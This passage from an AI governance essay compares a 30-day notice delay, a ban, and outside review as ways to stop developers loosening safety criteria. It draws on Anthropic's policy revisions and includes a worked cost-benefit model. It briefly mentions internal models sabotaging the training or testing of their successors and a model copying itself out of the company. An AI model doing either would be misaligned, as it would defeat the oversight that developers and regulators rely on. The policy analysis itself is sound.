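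Greenblatt answered that safety policies exist in large part so that people can comment on them in advance and press for better ones. If a company changes its policy at the last minute, people may not have time to understand the change before it matters. He therefore wanted a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as the company applies it, though he accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes do so. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and proposed that companies specify a period for comments before a change takes effect. He thought even a short period could have some value.

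His two points are compatible. If a developer learns three weeks before a launch that a criterion is too strict, it can still change the criterion under a 30-day rule, but it has to delay the launch by at least nine days.

Comments sometimes lead to changes. On 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers had asked about. One could have meant either that AI was doubling the pace of progress or that it was doubling researchers' productivity, a much easier threshold to reach. With a month's notice, the company could have fixed this before the policy took effect. But Anthropic described both edits as minor, so they don't show that critics can stop a change that a company really wants.

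Volunteer critics also have limited time. Greenblatt says this sort of criticism is a burden for him, and that he has left some of his concerns about AI companies unpublished as a result. If several developers each issued a notice every month, few volunteers would read them all. The rule would work better if a regulator or a paid reviewer had to examine every notice.

### What a ban offers instead

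Other companies can rely more on a ban than on a delay. Anthropic, for example, promises to match its competitors' safety only if it has strong evidence that they are all being careful. A promise that a competitor can drop with 30 days' notice is weaker evidence than one it can't drop. The notice would still let other companies reconsider their plans before the competitor released a riskier model.

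Breaking a ban would also attract more attention. GovAI argues that Anthropic's pause commitment increased the reputational risk of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have credibly signaled danger. It doubts that a risk report would provoke the same reaction, even one that called the risk unacceptable while defending the release. The reaction to a notice of override would probably be somewhere in between. The notice would list one failed criterion and one date, which journalists and legislators can follow more easily than a long report.

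A company can repeal a voluntary ban. Anthropic's board could end the pause commitment on the day the company published the new policy, so the commitment lasted only as long as the board supported it. A company that wants a lasting ban therefore needs a delay before it can repeal the ban. In Grossmann's experiment, too, most rule-makers who imposed a wait combined it with a cap.

A legislature can impose a ban that companies can't repeal, but it must first choose the criteria. If it forbade developers to loosen their current criteria, it would penalise those that had promised the most and give every developer a reason to promise little in future. Writing common criteria into law avoids this, but legislators would need to get them right and update them quickly enough.

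### Objections to the delay

Competitive pressure may last for months, so the people who want an override on day 1 may well want it just as much on day 30. Most people who rejected an unequal offer in the online ultimatum game still rejected it a day later, even though nothing had renewed their anger, whereas a developer's rivals will still be there in a month. The case for the delay therefore depends more on outside scrutiny and time to prepare than on cooling off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives time to prepare as a reason for slowing AI development in general, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A developer that has to wait 30 days anyway might also use them to meet the criterion.

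However, waiting can put a developer at a disadvantage. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every two weeks. At that pace, a single rival could release two models during a developer's 30-day delay. Rivals would also learn from the developer's notice that a launch was coming and that the new model had failed a test.

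But the rule causes no delay if the model meets its criteria, and a developer that expects trouble can give notice as soon as its model fails a test. If the law imposed the same wait on every large American developer, none of them could get ahead of the others by avoiding it, although foreign developers might gain an advantage. Without a law, one company would have to go first. Amodei thinks good practices can spread this way, because people who join Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. That seems more likely for practices that require little of a company than for one that can delay a launch.

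A developer might give notice of every conceivable loosening each month so that it always had one ready. The rule makes this harder by requiring test results when an override is for a particular model and by letting unconfirmed proposals lapse on day 60. For general policy changes, the rule should encourage early notice, as long as there aren't so many notices that nobody reads them.

Stopping a developer from redefining a criterion is harder. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that year's revision, notes that the old policy was about "containment" and the new one only about "security". Containment also covers the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, though the commentary adds that this made little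 difference at the ASL-3 level. The proposed rule would have required notice for either change if it made the criteria easier to meet.

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that a company might put off testing a model until it had loosened the criterion. The rule prevents this by using the criteria in force 30 days before release. But it can't prevent a developer from accepting a weaker argument without changing the wording.

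The wait could also become a formality. After a few uneventful months, a board may confirm overrides without much discussion. Written answers to objections would make this easier to spot, and a regulator could count how many proposals lapse or change during the wait. A count of zero would be as ambiguous as a low cancellation rate is for consumer contracts, because the board might be approving everything or executives might be proposing only what they can defend.

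The rule gives no protection after a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter. This stops the model from doing more harm, though someone may already have used it to break into a network or plan an attack.

Finally, a model can cause harm inside the company before release. Anthropic's policy describes the danger that models widely used at AI companies could interfere with how their successors are trained or tested. It gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. Delaying only the release might even increase the danger by giving the developer an extra month of exclusive use. For criteria about sabotage and automated research, the wait should therefore come before large-scale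 internal use. Anthropic already reviews models before internal deployment, as its *Risk Report* (2026) describes, and could give notice at that stage.

### Two past changes under a 30-day rule

Under a 30-day rule, the narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 could not have applied until 13 June, 22 days after the launch of Claude Opus 4. To launch on time under the new standard, Anthropic would have had to give notice by 22 April.

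Anthropic could probably have acted sooner. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that when the company launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, almost three months before Claude Opus 4, it already saw a "very real possibility" that its next models would need the stricter protections. According to Karnofsky, people at the company disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. A deadline in April would have given them a reason to settle the question sooner.

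Anthropic might also have met the old standard for three weeks. Greenblatt suggested that it may have had temporary measures that were good enough but too burdensome to keep up, and that it could have deleted any weights outside secure storage. The delay probably wouldn't have stopped the change, since Anthropic had a reasonable argument for at least part of it. But before the company relied on the exception, critics could have asked how many employees it covered.

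The end of the pause commitment is a harder test for the rule. Karnofsky had been urging the change since February 2025, so by February 2026 it had been through about a year of internal work and discussion. Another 30 days, until 26 March, would hardly have changed the minds of people who had waited that long.

Public comment might still have improved the new policy. GovAI suggested relatively easy additions, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability, but only after the policy had taken effect. GovAI's researchers also report that they disliked the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. A comment period can therefore help a company win support for a change it can justify.

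A ban would have had a much larger effect in both cases. In 2025 it would have held Anthropic to the old footnote for as long as the standard applied. In 2026 it would have kept the pause commitment in place, along with the pressure on staff to conclude that no model had crossed the next threshold. The company would eventually have had to pause or invoke its escape clause.

### Discretion, delay and ban for one release

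The earlier model comparing discretion, a delay and a ban shows which facts matter most when choosing a rule. Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system that fails a criterion, and plans to run it on the developer's own computers. The numbers are invented, and values are in points of benefit or harm to society as a whole.

- If the override is sound, releasing the model today is worth 10 points, spread evenly over the 120 days before a successor replaces it. So G = 10, and a 30-day wait costs c = 2.5.
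- One override in five is a mistake, so p = 0.2.
- The wait stops 30 percent of mistaken overrides (s = 0.3), or 60 percent if outside critics are effective (s = 0.6).
- A mistaken release does H points of harm.
- Under a ban, the developer never gets the model to pass, so the ban is worth 0.

Discretion is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × H, and the delay is worth 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × H.

| Harm from a mistaken release (H) | Discretion | Delay, s = 0.3 | Delay, s = 0.6 | Ban | Best |
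|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0 | Discretion if s = 0.3, delay if s = 0.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0 | Delay |
| 100 | −12 | −8 | −2 | 0 | Ban |

If the wait stops 30 percent of mistakes, the delay is the best option only when H is between about 33 and 43. If it stops 60 percent, H can be anywhere from about 17 to 75. Effective critics therefore make the delay much more useful, but the result usually depends more on H, because well-informed people might disagree about H by a factor of thousands and about p or s by only a factor of three or four. If H is 1,000 and s is 0.3, a ban is best unless fewer than about one override in a hundred is a mistake.

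H also varies between criteria. Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that the models available then would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if developers removed all their safeguards. Yet he didn't think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a big problem at that point.

Faster competition weakens the case for a delay. If a successor replaces the model after 60 days instead of 120, waiting loses the developer 5 points. The delay is then never the best policy when s is 0.3, and when s is 0.6 it is best only if H is between about 33 and 50.

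The example understates the value of a ban, because a developer can usually improve a model until it passes. Suppose the repair takes 40 days and makes the model safe. The ban is then worth 6.7 points, since society loses only the first 40 of the 120 days. Suppose also that the developer works on the repair during any wait, so that a lapsed override ends in a safe release too. With the successor again due after 120 days, the delay is best for some values of H only if the repair takes more than about 100 days when s is 0.3, or 50 days when s is 0.6. If the repair is faster, the developer should either release the model now or fix it first, depending on H.

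### Matching the rule to the criterion

A delay makes most sense when a criterion may be set at the wrong level, would take months to meet, and guards against harm the developer can stop. A developer that can meet a criterion in a few days has little need to override it, so a ban would burden it very little. A ban is also better where one mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Suitable rule |
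|---|---|---|
| Clear, slow to meet, and guarding against harm that the developer can stop | A minimum score on an honesty test for a chatbot that the company runs itself | 30-day delay |
| Clear and quick to meet | Finishing the planned safety tests before release | Ban |
| Clear, and guarding against severe harm that nobody can reverse | Keeping private the weights of a model that could help novices make biological weapons | Ban, preferably in law |
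| Dependent on judgement | A "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely | Outside review |

Security standards don't clearly suit either a delay or a ban. Nobody can recall stolen weights, which favours a ban, but the harm depends on how dangerous the model is. A developer could use a delay for today's weaker models and a ban for any model whose theft could be disastrous.

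Neither a delay nor a ban on changing a policy constrains a developer much when the policy's criteria depend on judgement, because the developer can reach a more convenient conclusion without changing the wording. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner reports that the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that the threshold had been met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first covers only one model. But an outsider could not have predicted either statement from the wording of the policy, and a 30-day wait before changing that wording would have made no difference. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably best for third parties to decide whether a developer's arguments for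 such judgements are adequate.
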